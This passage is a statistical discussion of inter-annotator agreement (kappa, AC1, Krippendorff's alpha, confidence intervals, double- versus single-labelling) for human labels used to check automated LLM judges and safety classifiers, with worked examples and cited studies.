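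Agreement should also be calculated on labels in the form that the analysis will use. With three safety classes instead of two, agreement between the same experts was 78.1% and kappa was 0.60. The researchers measured the accuracy of automated safety classifiers against yes-or-no labels, so the two-class kappa of 0.71 is the relevant one.

### Overlaps with extra flagged outputs

The running example's overlap needs no weights because it takes four outputs from each of 24 equal cells, but an overlap with extra flagged outputs does need them. In the earlier example of a rare behaviour, the judge flagged 5% of the pool, and people labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs. Suppose two people label all 200 (these numbers are also illustrative).

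| | Both positive | Only the first | Only the second | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged outputs | 66 | 4 | 4 | 26 |
| 100 unflagged outputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 97 |
| Whole sample, unweighted | 33.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 61.5% |
| Pool, weighted | 4.25% | 1.15% | 1.15% | 93.45% |

The last row is the stratified mean of the first two, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The usual formulas then apply to it.

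| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 95% | 97.7% |
| Kappa | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Positives that the other person confirms | 93% | 79% |

Adding flagged outputs raised kappa and lowered AC1, even though the same annotators worked in the same way. The weighted kappa describes the pool but is much noisier because it depends heavily on the three unflagged outputs that at least one annotator marked positive.

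Averaging the kappas of the flagged and unflagged outputs doesn't give the pool's kappa, because the average leaves out the agreement that comes from telling the two groups apart. Kappa is 0.81 among the flagged outputs and 0.49 among the unflagged ones, and their average using the stratum weights is 0.51.

Abdelnasser and colleagues, for example, used an enriched sample of 1,440 responses. They drew 20 responses for each combination of 12 harm categories and six varieties of Arabic in the prompts, and aimed for about half of each 20 to have been flagged by at least one safety classifier. In their final labels, the experts marked 42% of the sample as unsafe. The most accurate of the classifiers flagged only 4% to 20% of all responses to the benchmark, depending on the model. The kappa of 0.71 for safety therefore applies to a nearly balanced sample, and the value for all responses could be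 quite different.

### Double-labelling a sample and single-labelling the rest

For the prompts themselves, the SalamahBench researchers drew the 500 double-labelled ones at random from 10,754, so their agreement figures need no weights.

| Decision | Prompts | Agreement (95% interval) | Kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or not | 500 | 94.4% (92.0% to 96.1%) | 0.820 (0.754 to 0.880) |
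| Suggested category correct or not | 291 | 94.2% (90.8% to 96.3%) | 0.839 (0.757 to 0.908) |
| Final label, 12 classes | 500 | 91.0% (88.2% to 93.2%) | 0.888 (0.855 to 0.918) |

Given these results, one of the two experts labelled the other 10,254 prompts alone. The whole job took 11,254 labels, 48% fewer than the 21,508 needed to label every prompt twice.

That was a defensible decision, but the highest kappa in the table is the least trustworthy. The final label has the lowest agreement but the highest kappa because kappa's estimate of chance agreement is much lower with 12 classes (about 20%) than with two (about 69%). That estimate assumes the experts chose among the classes independently, when they started from the same suggestion. The kappa of 0.82 for harmfulness doesn't have this problem. The 94.4% agreement on harmfulness implies that a second expert would have disputed that label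 on about 570 of the 10,254 prompts.

That estimate also depends on the labelling staying as consistent as it was at the start. The experts finished the overlap before the single labelling began, so it can't reveal any later drift. Holding back some of the 500 second labels and spreading them over the rest of the work would have let them check for drift without adding any labels.

### Setting a threshold in advance

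If a decision depends on the level of agreement, the evaluator should write down the rule before collecting the labels. Rodrigues (2026) did this in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, a study of whether AI agents on a team adopt one another's mistakes. Three automated judges read 1,832 outputs and decided, for each of six facts, whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own or only reported another agent's claim.

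Before running the judges, Rodrigues selected 120 outputs for a person to label, stratified by experimental condition and by the agent's role in the team. The plan fixed the instructions and required that the annotator be someone other than the author and use no model. Under the plan, the paper could describe the judges' scores as checked against a human only if kappa between the annotator and the majority of the judges was at least 0.60 over the 720 facts. Otherwise, it would report the annotator's rates beside the judges' rates.

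The plan makes a bad result harder to explain away, but it compares a single annotator with the judges, so it can't show whether two people would agree. The raw agreement needed to reach the kappa threshold of 0.60 also depends on how many facts are positive. Based on the judges' rates in each condition, roughly 11% of the 720 facts would be positive, which means the threshold requires about 92% agreement. If half were positive, 80% would be enough.

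The second version of the paper, which includes runs from November 2026, still lists the human labels as pending and names the lack of human validation as its main limitation. The three judges agreed well with one another, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.763. But as Rodrigues acknowledges, this shows only that the judges are consistent, and they could all be labelling the outputs differently from how a person would.

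## What can a small overlap show, and what can it not show?

Suppose two people agree on 45 of 50 outputs. Observed agreement is 90%, but the Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 79% to 96%. Kappa is less certain still. The simplest large-sample formula for its standard error is

standard error = √(P_o(1 − P_o)/n)/(1 − P_e)

where n is the number of outputs in the overlap. The square root is the standard error of observed agreement, and dividing by 1 − P_e magnifies it. If both people mark half the outputs positive, P_e is 0.5 and the error doubles. If both mark 10% positive, P_e is 0.82 and the error grows more than fivefold. With 45 agreements in 50, kappa is 0.80 in the first case, with an interval of 0.63 to 0.97. In the second case it is 0.44, and the interval runs from about 0 to 0.9, which covers nearly everything from chance agreement to near-perfect agreement.

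The table applies the formula to four sizes of overlap, assuming 90% agreement throughout.

| Outputs in the overlap | Interval for agreement | Kappa, 50% positive | Kappa, 25% positive | Kappa, 10% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% | 0.54 to 1.06 | 0.38 to 1.08 | −0.29 to 1.17 |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.51 to 0.96 | −0.02 to 0.91 |
| 96 | 82% to 95% | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.57 to 0.89 | 0.11 to 0.78 |
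| 200 | 85% to 93% | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.62 to 0.84 | 0.21 to 0.68 |

In the running example, the two labels match on 87 of the 96 outputs. The interval for agreement is 83% to 95%, and the kappa of 0.74 has an interval of 0.58 to 0.90. These intervals account for chance in which outputs landed in the overlap but not in who labelled them, so they describe these annotators and not others the evaluator might have hired.

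### Why the formula is rough

Kappa can't exceed 1, so the upper limits in the first row are impossible. NCSS's *Confidence Intervals for Kappa*, a guide to planning sample sizes, notes that Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt found faulty assumptions behind the formula in 1969, but that its results are often close to those of their more accurate version. The simple formula treats chance agreement as known, although the evaluator estimates it from the same labels. When both people mark the same share π positive, the more accurate version reduces to

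variance = (1 − κ)/n × [(1 − κ)(1 − 2κ) + κ(2 − κ)/(2π(1 − π))]

where κ is kappa. At even prevalence the two formulas agree. At 10% prevalence with 50 outputs, the better one narrows the interval to about 0.04 to 0.85, which is still very wide.

Both formulas also assume that estimates of kappa follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when there are few positives. With five disagreements in 50 outputs and a prevalence of about 10%, both people label only two or three of the same outputs positive. If the disagreements split three to two, kappa is 0.39 with two shared positives and 0.49 with three, so a single output changes kappa by 0.10. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, warn that large-sample intervals become unreliable with two raters and fewer than 30 items, or when agreement is above about 0.90.

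The bootstrap doesn't assume that kappa estimates follow a bell curve. The evaluator draws 96 outputs from the overlap with replacement, keeps both labels for each, recalculates kappa, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which can never go above 1. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested this method on simulated data with three to ten raters and true agreement values from 0.40 to 0.93. The bootstrap intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time with 200 items, and somewhat less often with 50 or 100. The study didn't simulate two raters.

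But the bootstrap can only reuse disagreements that are already in the sample. If two people truly agree on 99% of outputs, about 60% of overlaps with 50 outputs contain no disagreement at all. Every resample then shows full agreement too, so the interval shrinks to a single value, as it does with the usual formula for a cell of 25 with no disagreements. This happens more often the closer the true rate is to 100%. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) describes a proof that, in the worst case, the coverage of such intervals is zero for any function of proportions, however large the sample. For a single proportion such as observed agreement, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling, which gave acceptable coverage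 at every sample size and rate it tested.

Exact methods calculate confidence limits directly from the probabilities of all possible tables of counts. *Exact one-sided confidence limits for Cohen's kappa as a measurement of agreement* gives such a method for two raters and yes-or-no labels, because neither large-sample nor bootstrap intervals guarantee their stated coverage. An exact lower limit is the smallest kappa at which a result at least as good as the observed one would still have more than a 5% chance. This guarantee usually makes the limit somewhat conservative, which is what an evaluator needs when checking whether agreement is good enough.

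According to Vanbelle and colleagues, several common packages report a standard error that is valid only for testing whether kappa is zero, so evaluators should also check which one their software reports. When two people mark the same share of outputs positive, that standard error is about 1/√n, whatever kappa is. With 96 outputs, it gives a margin of ±0.20. This is too wide for the running example, where the correct margin is ±0.16, and too narrow at 10% prevalence with 90% agreement, where the correct margin is ±0.29.

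Krippendorff's alpha, the better coefficient for rotating pairs, has a similar problem. Its usual bootstrap recalculates the observed disagreement in each resample but keeps the expected disagreement fixed. When Zapf and colleagues tested it with 100 items, the median coverage of its 95% intervals was 60%. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) found coverage was good when alpha was low and fell rapidly as alpha rose. Resampling whole outputs and recalculating both quantities avoids this.

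### How many outputs a given margin takes

Three medical papers illustrate the sample sizes involved. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI* used the simple formula with a margin of ±0.20 and an expected kappa of 0.35 on a three-way classification, which gave about 56 items. *The accuracy of recording malaria rapid diagnostic test (RDT) results* planned for a margin of ±0.10 and needed up to 236 items, for kappas of 0.7 to 0.9 and prevalences of 30% to 70%. An example in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* uses 784 items, which corresponds to a margin of ±0.05 for a kappa of 0.70 at 50% prevalence.

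With the running example's kappa and prevalence, the more accurate formula gives 62 outputs for ±0.20, about 250 for ±0.10 and about 990 for ±0.05, which is more than the whole sample of 600. Even ±0.20 for each of the six models separately would take about 370 second labels, nearly four times as many as the example has.

### Three annotators in Poland

Landowska, Kłopotek and Zhang (2026), in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland*, used an overlap of about this size. Their index counts newspaper articles that a keyword filter links to uncertainty about economic policy. To check the filter, three annotators read 600 articles and decided whether each was about such uncertainty. Each pair of annotators independently labelled 40 shared articles, for a total overlap of 120.

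| Pair | Both yes | Only the first | Only the second | Both no | Agreement | Kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75.0% | 0.47 (0.16 to 0.73) |
| A1 and A3 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 92.5% | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.00) |
| A2 and A3 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 95.0% | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.00) |
| All pairs | 66 | 9 | 6 | 39 | 87.5% | 0.74 (0.60 to 0.85) |

The pooled kappa is the same as in the running example and is fairly well determined. The kappa for A1 and A2 is not well determined, because its interval runs from very poor to good agreement.

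Still, the overlap suggests that something differed between the pairs. If all 120 articles had been equally likely to cause a disagreement, the 15 disagreements would split as unevenly as 10, 3 and 2 in only one or two studies in a hundred. It is harder to say what differed. A1 and A2 disagreed five times in each direction, so neither was stricter, and both agreed well with A3. The pairs also labelled different articles, so the 40 that A1 and A2 shared may have been harder. Checking whether the third annotator nearly always overruled the same person when settling those ten disagreements could help explain the difference.

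The annotators also recorded how confident they were in each label. When both chose the highest level, they disagreed on 2 of 49 articles. When at least one of them marked the article as a hard call, they disagreed on 4 of 13. Landowska and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreement reflects ambiguous articles, not inconsistent use of the guidelines. That is plausible, but 13 articles is a small sample, and an annotator who misunderstands a rule can still apply it confidently.

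### Does passing a threshold on a small overlap mean anything?

Researchers often have two people label a small test set, then have one person label each remaining item if kappa passes a threshold. In *Can We Rely on IRR?*, Eagan, Rogers and colleagues (2017) reviewed articles on computer-supported learning and found that more than 97% seemed to follow this routine. They tested the routine with simulated data.

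The researchers simulated datasets of 10,000 items with yes-or-no labels from two raters, drawing each full dataset's true kappa at random from 0.30 to 1.00. They took a random test set from each dataset and checked whether the test set's kappa exceeded 0.65, a common threshold. They counted an error when the test set passed but the full dataset's kappa was below 0.65. They tried seven test set sizes and six base rates (the share of items the first rater marks positive), with 12,000 datasets for each of the 42 combinations. The table shows some of the error rates.

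| Base rate | 20 items | 80 items | 200 items | 800 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.4% | 36.7% | 36.4% | 19.9% |
| 10% | 22.8% | 17.9% | 11.8% | 6.1% |
| 30% | 22.9% | 11.0% | 7.3% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 20.4% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 3.4% |

The error rate was below 5% in only 4 of the 42 combinations, all of which had at least 400 items and a base rate of at least 20%. It was above 20% in 15 combinations. A second set of simulations, with full datasets of 1,000 items and test sets of up to 500, gave similar results, with error rates below 5% in 6 of 42 combinations. Eagan and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the routine with caution, and propose using a simulation-based significance test, Shaffer's rho, alongside it.

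These percentages depend heavily on the range of true kappas. At a 50% base rate, the published figures closely match the simple formula's predictions if true kappas are spread evenly from 0.30 to 1.00 and the error rate is the share of datasets below 0.65 that pass. With 80 items, the formula gives about 10%, and the simulation gave 9.5%. If the kappas below the threshold extended down to 0 instead of 0.30, the formula would give about 5%, because datasets with very low kappas almost never pass. If they all lay between 0.55 and 0.65, it would give nearly 30%. The simulations therefore show that datasets just below the threshold often pass when the test set is small, but the number of items needed to keep the error rate under 5% depends on the range of true kappas.

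### The reply

He, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen's Kappa*, object that the simulations treat passing a sample when the true kappa is 0.64 as just as bad a mistake as passing one when it is 0.30. They also think a 5% limit on such mistakes is too strict and prefer 20%, by analogy with the conventional 80% power of a study. In their own simulations, they set the true kappa at a chosen distance below the threshold and measured how often a sample passed, using 100,000 samples for each setting.

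The middle columns of the table give their results for a threshold of 0.65. The last column repeats one of these cases at 10% prevalence, using values calculated from the probabilities of the four possible pairs of labels.

| Items | True kappa 0.60 | True kappa 0.55 | True kappa 0.45 | True kappa 0.45, 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31.4% | 17.5% | 3.6% | about 12% |
| 100 | 26.8% | 11.0% | 0.9% | about 7% |
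| 200 | 17.6% | 3.9% | under 0.1% | about 2% |

On this evidence, He and colleagues consider samples of 60 to 200 usable. A sample of 60 that passes is unlikely to come from data with a kappa of 0.45, and a sample of 200 is unlikely to come from data with a kappa of 0.55. They suggest requiring a kappa of 0.75 on a sample of 200 to give assurance that the true kappa is above 0.65. Data with a true kappa of 0.65 would then pass only 2.4% of the time.

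Their first objection is sound, since a threshold of 0.65 is arbitrary and a shortfall of 0.01 matters little. But their results apply only to fairly common labels, because they built each population from random yes-or-no labels and then added agreements equally likely to be positive or negative, which keeps the prevalence near one half. At 10% prevalence, data with a true kappa of 0.45 pass several times as often (last column). The stricter rule is also weaker at this prevalence, since data with a true kappa of 0.65 would reach 0.75 in a sample of 200 more than 10% of the time. The warning from Eagan and colleagues is therefore more accurate for rare behaviours.

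Raising the threshold, as suggested, is similar to requiring the lower limit of kappa's confidence interval to exceed 0.65. With 200 items and even prevalence, an observed kappa of 0.75 has a lower limit of about 0.66, so the two rules are nearly the same. The lower-limit rule also adjusts automatically when the sample is smaller or the label is rarer.

Neither set of simulations includes repeated attempts. In the routine that Eagan and colleagues describe, raters who fail discuss their differences, often revise the definition, and try again on a new test set. If the discussion doesn't improve agreement, raters with a true kappa of 0.55 pass a 100-item test 11% of the time on the first attempt but nearly 30% of the time within three attempts. An evaluator should therefore report how many attempts it took to pass.

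### Problems that 96 outputs can expose

The running example's overlap of 96 outputs is large enough to catch a misread rubric. If one annotator misunderstands a rule that affects 3% of outputs, there is about a 95% chance that the overlap includes at least one of them. With an overlap of 20, the rule would have to affect about 14% of outputs to give the same chance. A single disagreement doesn't look like a pattern in the numbers, so the evaluator has to read the disputed outputs, of which there are only nine, and ask both annotators for their reasons. Reading them will probably be more useful than calculating another coefficient.

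A small overlap can also reveal an annotator who is much too strict or too lenient. Vanbelle and colleagues use a hypothetical case in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Four of them each call 6 to 9 recordings abnormal, and the fifth calls 12 abnormal. The first four agree with one another on 85% to 95% of recordings, but the fifth agrees with them on only 45% to 60%. Twenty items are enough here because the fifth obstetrician can be compared with four colleagues.

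With only two annotators, the evaluator can look at the direction of their disagreements. If both are equally strict, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. The example's split of five to four gives no sign of a difference in strictness, but a split at least as lopsided as eight to one would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. With four annotators in rotating pairs, each one labels 48 of the 96 outputs. An annotator who flags half the outputs when colleagues flag a quarter would produce about 12 extra positives, which is easy to notice. One who flags 30% would produce two or three extra, which could easily be chance.

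The overlap would also reveal serious inconsistency. If kappa had been 0.30 with the same prevalence, the interval would have been about 0.09 to 0.51, and the evaluator could have safely concluded that the rubric or the training needed work before anyone labelled more outputs.

### Claims that 96 outputs can't support

Separate agreement figures for each model or domain are mostly noise, because the overlap has only 16 outputs per model and 24 per domain. If the nine disagreements fell at random, there would be nearly an 80% chance that at least one model had none, and nearly a one-in-four chance that some model had four or more. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that one model is easy to label and another is hard. About 16 of the 24 model-domain cells would show perfect agreement by luck alone, and four matches out of four are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 47%. Drawing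 four outputs per cell balances the overlap across models and domains, but four are too few to report agreement for each cell.

A small overlap also cannot show that agreement meets a threshold when the observed kappa passes it only narrowly. At the example's prevalence, the observed kappa has to be about 0.75 before its lower limit reaches 0.60, and about 0.79 before it reaches 0.65. The example's kappa of 0.74 passes both thresholds, but its lower limit is only 0.58. An evaluator can say that the best estimate is above both thresholds, but not that the labels have been shown to meet either.

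Drift is hard to detect even if the evaluator spreads the 96 double-labelled items over the whole labelling period. With only nine disagreements, about eight would have to fall in the same half of the work for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If the annotators finish the overlap early, their agreement on it may overstate the quality of later labels, since James cites research in which long sessions without breaks tired annotators and made their responses more variable.

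Finally, two annotators can agree and both be wrong. Suppose the rubric counts exaggerated praise as flattery, but both annotators regard praise for the user's question as ordinary politeness. They will agree on every such output, and kappa won't reveal the error even if these outputs make up a fifth of all violations. A larger overlap between the same two people wouldn't reveal it either. James warns that this risk is greatest among similar experts, who may agree closely because they share the same biases. To find shared errors, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the group, such as labels from someone with a different background or a few outputs whose correct label is known from how they were made.

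## How do annotators' errors affect the results, and when is a second label worth buying?

When an annotator mislabels an output and the judge gets it right, the results record an error by the judge. Suppose two annotators each mislabel a share e of outputs, independently of each other and equally often on violations and clean outputs. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

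If two annotators agree on 90% of outputs, each one's error rate is about 5%. Even a perfect judge would then match either annotator only about 95% of the time.

When violations are the minority, annotators' errors lower a judge's measured sensitivity more than its measured specificity. If 1,000 of 4,000 outputs break the rubric, an annotator with a 5% error rate marks 950 of them as violations, along with 150 of the 3,000 clean outputs. A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 855 of the 950 and 15 of the 150, so it appears to catch 870 of 1,100 violations, or 79%. Its apparent specificity only falls to 89%, because mistakes make up a much smaller share of the outputs the annotator marked clean.

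| True rate | Rate from single labels | Apparent sensitivity of this judge | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 86% | 95% |
| 25% | 27.5% | 79% | 86% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% | 50% |

When the true violation rate is 5%, half the items that annotators mark as violations are clean, so sensitivity measured against their labels can't distinguish this judge from a perfect one. The measured violation rate is also nearly double the true rate. Correcting the judge with PPI or Rogan–Gladen doesn't help, because those methods estimate the rate the annotators would report if they labelled the whole pool.

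An evaluator who knew the annotators' error rates could correct their labels too, but agreement doesn't show whether they tend to miss violations or raise false alarms. If two equally accurate annotators each mark 25% of outputs as violations and agree on 90% of outputs, the true rate is about 22% if they err at the same rate on violations and non-violations. It is 31% if they only miss violations and 20% if they only raise false alarms.

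### Errors that people and the judge share

All these calculations assume independent errors. In the previous section's example, both annotators treated exaggerated praise as ordinary politeness and so missed a fifth of all violations. Suppose the judge misses the same fifth and catches 90% of the rest. If the annotators make no other mistakes, they agree with each other perfectly, and the judge's sensitivity appears to be 90% when it is actually 72%.

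Independent errors by annotators usually make a good judge look worse, while shared errors make it look better. A judge can easily share errors with people if its developers trained it on similar labels or if both follow the same badly worded rubric. Unusually high agreement can be a sign of shared errors. For example, if two annotators agree on 90% of outputs and the judge matches one of them on 98%, the judge probably shares some of that person's errors.

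### New outputs or second labels

An evaluator with money for B labels can label B outputs once each or fewer outputs several times. Each output has some probability that a randomly chosen annotator would mark it positive. The between-item variance measures how much this probability differs from output to output, and the within-item variance measures how much labels on the same output differ. With k labels per output, there are B/k outputs, so the between-item part of the error is k × between-item variance/B. The within-item part averages out over all B labels. Together they give

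variance of the mean = (k × between-item variance + within-item variance)/B

Only the first term depends on k, and it grows with k, so one label per output gives the most precise estimate.

For yes-or-no labels, the within-item variance is half the rate at which two annotators disagree. If they agree 90% of the time and the true rate is 25%, the within-item variance is 0.05 and the between-item variance is about 0.15.

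| Labels per output | Outputs for 600 labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | ±3.6 points |
| 2 | 300 | ±4.7 points |
| 3 | 200 | ±5.7 points |

By the same formula, using the running example's 96 second labels on new outputs instead would narrow the margin from ±3.6 to ±3.3 points. Checking whether the annotators agree therefore loses little precision.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, with real ratings, rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

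Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for choosing the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers, as an evaluator does when choosing between two judges. If each label is correct with probability q, the measured difference in accuracy is on average 2q − 1 times the true difference. Taking the majority of three labels per output multiplies that factor by at most 1.5. Using those labels on three times as many outputs, one each, divides the noise by √3, or about 1.73, so it helps more. The proof covers large label budgets, and a search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception at smaller ones.

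The theorem fails if the labels make the worse judge look better. Suppose only the first judge is right on 6% of outputs and only the second on 4%, so the first is two points more accurate. If annotators are right on 75% of the outputs in the 6% group and 95% of those in the 4% group, single labels put the worse judge ahead by 0.6 points on average, while the majority of three labels puts the better judge ahead by 0.2 points. Single labels can reverse the ranking in this way when the worse judge makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

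### When a second label is worth buying

Second labels can improve precision when outputs are expensive. A chatbot reply costs almost nothing to generate, but a long run by an AI agent may take hours of computing. Two labels per output beat one if

cost of an output/cost of a label > 2 × between-item variance/within-item variance

With the variances above, a second label is worth buying only if an output costs more than six times as much as a label. The threshold is lower if annotators disagree more often.

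Extra labels can also be worth buying to reduce bias, which the variance formula ignores. With a 5% error rate and a true rate of 25%, single labels overstate the rate by 2.5 points however many outputs people label. In adjudication, two people label each output independently and a third settles the disagreements. If the third person also labels independently, this gives the same result as a majority of three, with about 210 labels per 100 outputs instead of 300. It would cut the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%.

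With 600 labels, an evaluator can adjudicate about 286 outputs and estimate the rate with a typical error (the square root of its MSE) of 2.6 points, compared with 3.1 for 600 outputs labelled once. Below roughly 300 labels, single labels are better because noise adds more error than bias does. Single labels are also better when the true rate is near 50%, because misses and false alarms cancel. They are often better for comparing models too. If annotators make the same kinds of errors on every model's outputs, a 10-point gap between two models shrinks to nine points but doesn't change direction.

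Adjudicated labels are more worthwhile in a reference set used to measure the judge's errors. In the example at the start of this section, adjudication would raise the judge's apparent sensitivity from 79% to 88%, close to the true 90%.

A cheaper method is to recheck only the outputs on which the judge and the annotator disagree. If their errors are independent and the recheck is accurate, this works well and gives an apparent sensitivity of just under 91%. But if they make some of the same errors, the recheck misses all of these and corrects only the annotator's mistakes that count against the judge. The evaluator should therefore also recheck a random sample of the outputs on which they agree.

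More labels don't help if an output misleads nearly everyone. Dorner and Hardt point out that majority voting doesn't help if annotators always get some items right and the others wrong. In that case, the third annotator should be someone who knows more about the subject, and the evaluator should clarify the rubric before anyone labels more outputs.

Dorner and Hardt recommend single labels for the test set, but they advise first collecting several labels for each item in a small sample, to find ambiguities in the task and adjust the instructions or the choice of annotators.

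### Comparing the judge with people fairly

To find out whether a judge is as good as a person, an evaluator needs to compare judge–human agreement with human–human agreement on the same outputs, using the same measure. In the running example, that means calculating both on the 96 outputs in the overlap, not calculating the judge's agreement on all 600. Even then, the margin of error for the difference between the two would be about ±7 points if the judge and an annotator disagree on 14% of outputs.

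The judge and the people also have to be compared against the same kind of label, whether one person's or a majority's. If each person mislabels 5% of outputs, two people agree on about 90%, but one person agrees with the majority of three others on 94%. A judge as accurate as a person would also agree with that majority on 94%, and comparing this with the 90% for pairs of people would make it look better than a person. The comparison by Huang and colleagues described earlier favours their judge in this way, because it compares the judge's agreement with a majority of five experts to the agreement between pairs of experts.

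### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Some researchers treat human–human agreement as the highest score a judge can meaningfully reach. The reasoning is that if people agree on only 90% of outputs, a judge that scores higher must be fitting noise in the labels. There is a real limit, but it is higher than that. If annotators' errors are independent and symmetric and they agree on a share A of outputs, a perfect judge matches one of them on a share of

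(1 + √(2A − 1))/2

This is 95% when people agree on 90% of outputs, 89% when they agree on 80%, and 82% when they agree on 70%.

Human agreement isn't a ceiling on a judge's agreement with people when the labels are opinions, either. If 70% of people would flag an output and 30% would not, two randomly chosen people agree about it 58% of the time, while a judge that gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. James cites 2022 work by Richie and colleagues that also rejects human agreement as a hard ceiling and recommends weighting or calibrating annotators instead of assuming they are equally reliable.

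The objection seems arithmetically right to me, but a score above human–human agreement doesn't prove that the judge is better, because shared errors can also produce such a score.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal way to decide whether a judge can replace human annotators. It works as follows:

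1. At least three people label the same random sample of items.
2. The evaluator leaves out one person and, for each item, checks whether the judge or that person agrees with more of the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a win for both.
3. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's share of wins is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the judge's lower cost.
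4. The evaluator repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The researchers suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. They say the t-test needs at least 30 items and 50 to 100 are usually enough, though with an ε of 0.1 it typically took 100 to 150. Two annotators are too few for a reliable test, because leaving one out leaves only one other, which isn't a consensus to compare with. Each output in the running example's overlap would therefore need a third label, with the same three people labelling every output.

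They tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, images of skin lesions and comparisons of chatbot answers. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting. Results also varied within datasets. On skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with those about shape.

The result depends heavily on ε. With ε above 0.3, almost every model tested passed on almost every dataset, and with ε below 0.05 almost none did. With ε at 0.2, a judge can pass even if it loses to each expert somewhat more often than it wins, so a pass doesn't show that the judge is as good as an expert.

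The allowance is especially generous for rare behaviours. If 5% of outputs break the rubric and the annotators never err, a judge that flags nothing scores only five points below each of them, well within any of the suggested values. Similarly, in one of the datasets, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, and a weak model, Mistral-v3, did best on consistency mainly because it also gave most of them the top score. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of their test that reweights the items to correct for uneven labels, and an evaluator looking for violations should use it.

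### A test for rotating annotators

Evaluators often can't have the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to, though each item still needs at least three human labels. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three labels for each and replaces one of them with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The judge passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% level, an increase in disagreement (one minus alpha) of more than a tenth. Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, the judge that flags nothing would fail. In the example with perfect annotators, it would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

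In trials with 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with one standard prompting method. Counting each judge's best result from up to five methods raised this to 95 (47%). The second figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the best method on the same items used for the test. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, while none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human annotators' alpha was 0.90.

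Replacing a person with the judge raised agreement in 49 of the 71 passes, which is further evidence against treating human agreement as a ceiling. One image dataset also had reference labels, so the researchers could check the pass or fail verdicts. Of the nine combinations of judge and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

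About 100 items were often enough, although yes-or-no labels need more. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha between people is below 0.2, since a judge that guesses at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1. They acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the judge shares with people.

### When competent people disagree

Two careful people can reasonably differ about whether a compliment is flattery, although we have so far treated every disagreement as somebody's mistake. For such an output, a single "correct" label can only be a convention. Dorner and Hardt, for example, define it as the majority vote of the whole population of possible annotators. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that a majority label hides how divided people were, since a narrow majority and a near-unanimous one produce the same label.

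The definition of the violation rate can change the result a lot. Suppose that everyone would flag 20% of the outputs, 40% of people would flag each of another 30%, and nobody would flag the rest. The rate is 20% if it counts the outputs that most people would flag, and 32% if it is the chance that a random person would flag a random output. One label per output, from a random person, gives an unbiased estimate of the 32%. Estimating the 20% takes many labels per output, because small panels often produce the wrong majority on the contested ones. Panels of three would give about 31% on average, and even panels of 25 would give about 25%.

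This is why some researchers recommend far more labels per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) treat the truth about an item as the whole distribution of people's responses. They simulated comparisons between two models, using response patterns fitted to real datasets such as ratings of toxic comments. For many common measures, five to ten responses per item were not enough. With a fixed total budget, as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items.

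Their finding doesn't contradict the variance formula, which applies to a plain average. One of their main measures was the average absolute difference between a model's and people's mean responses to each item. Noise in those means makes the difference larger on every item, and labelling more items doesn't remove it. If individual responses have a standard deviation of one point, a perfect model would seem to be about 0.5 points off with five responses per item from the model and five from people, and about 0.1 points off with 100 from each.

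*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), a later study of categorical labels, found that on every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for at least one measure. The smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten labels per item, but the best balance between items and labels per item depended on the measure.

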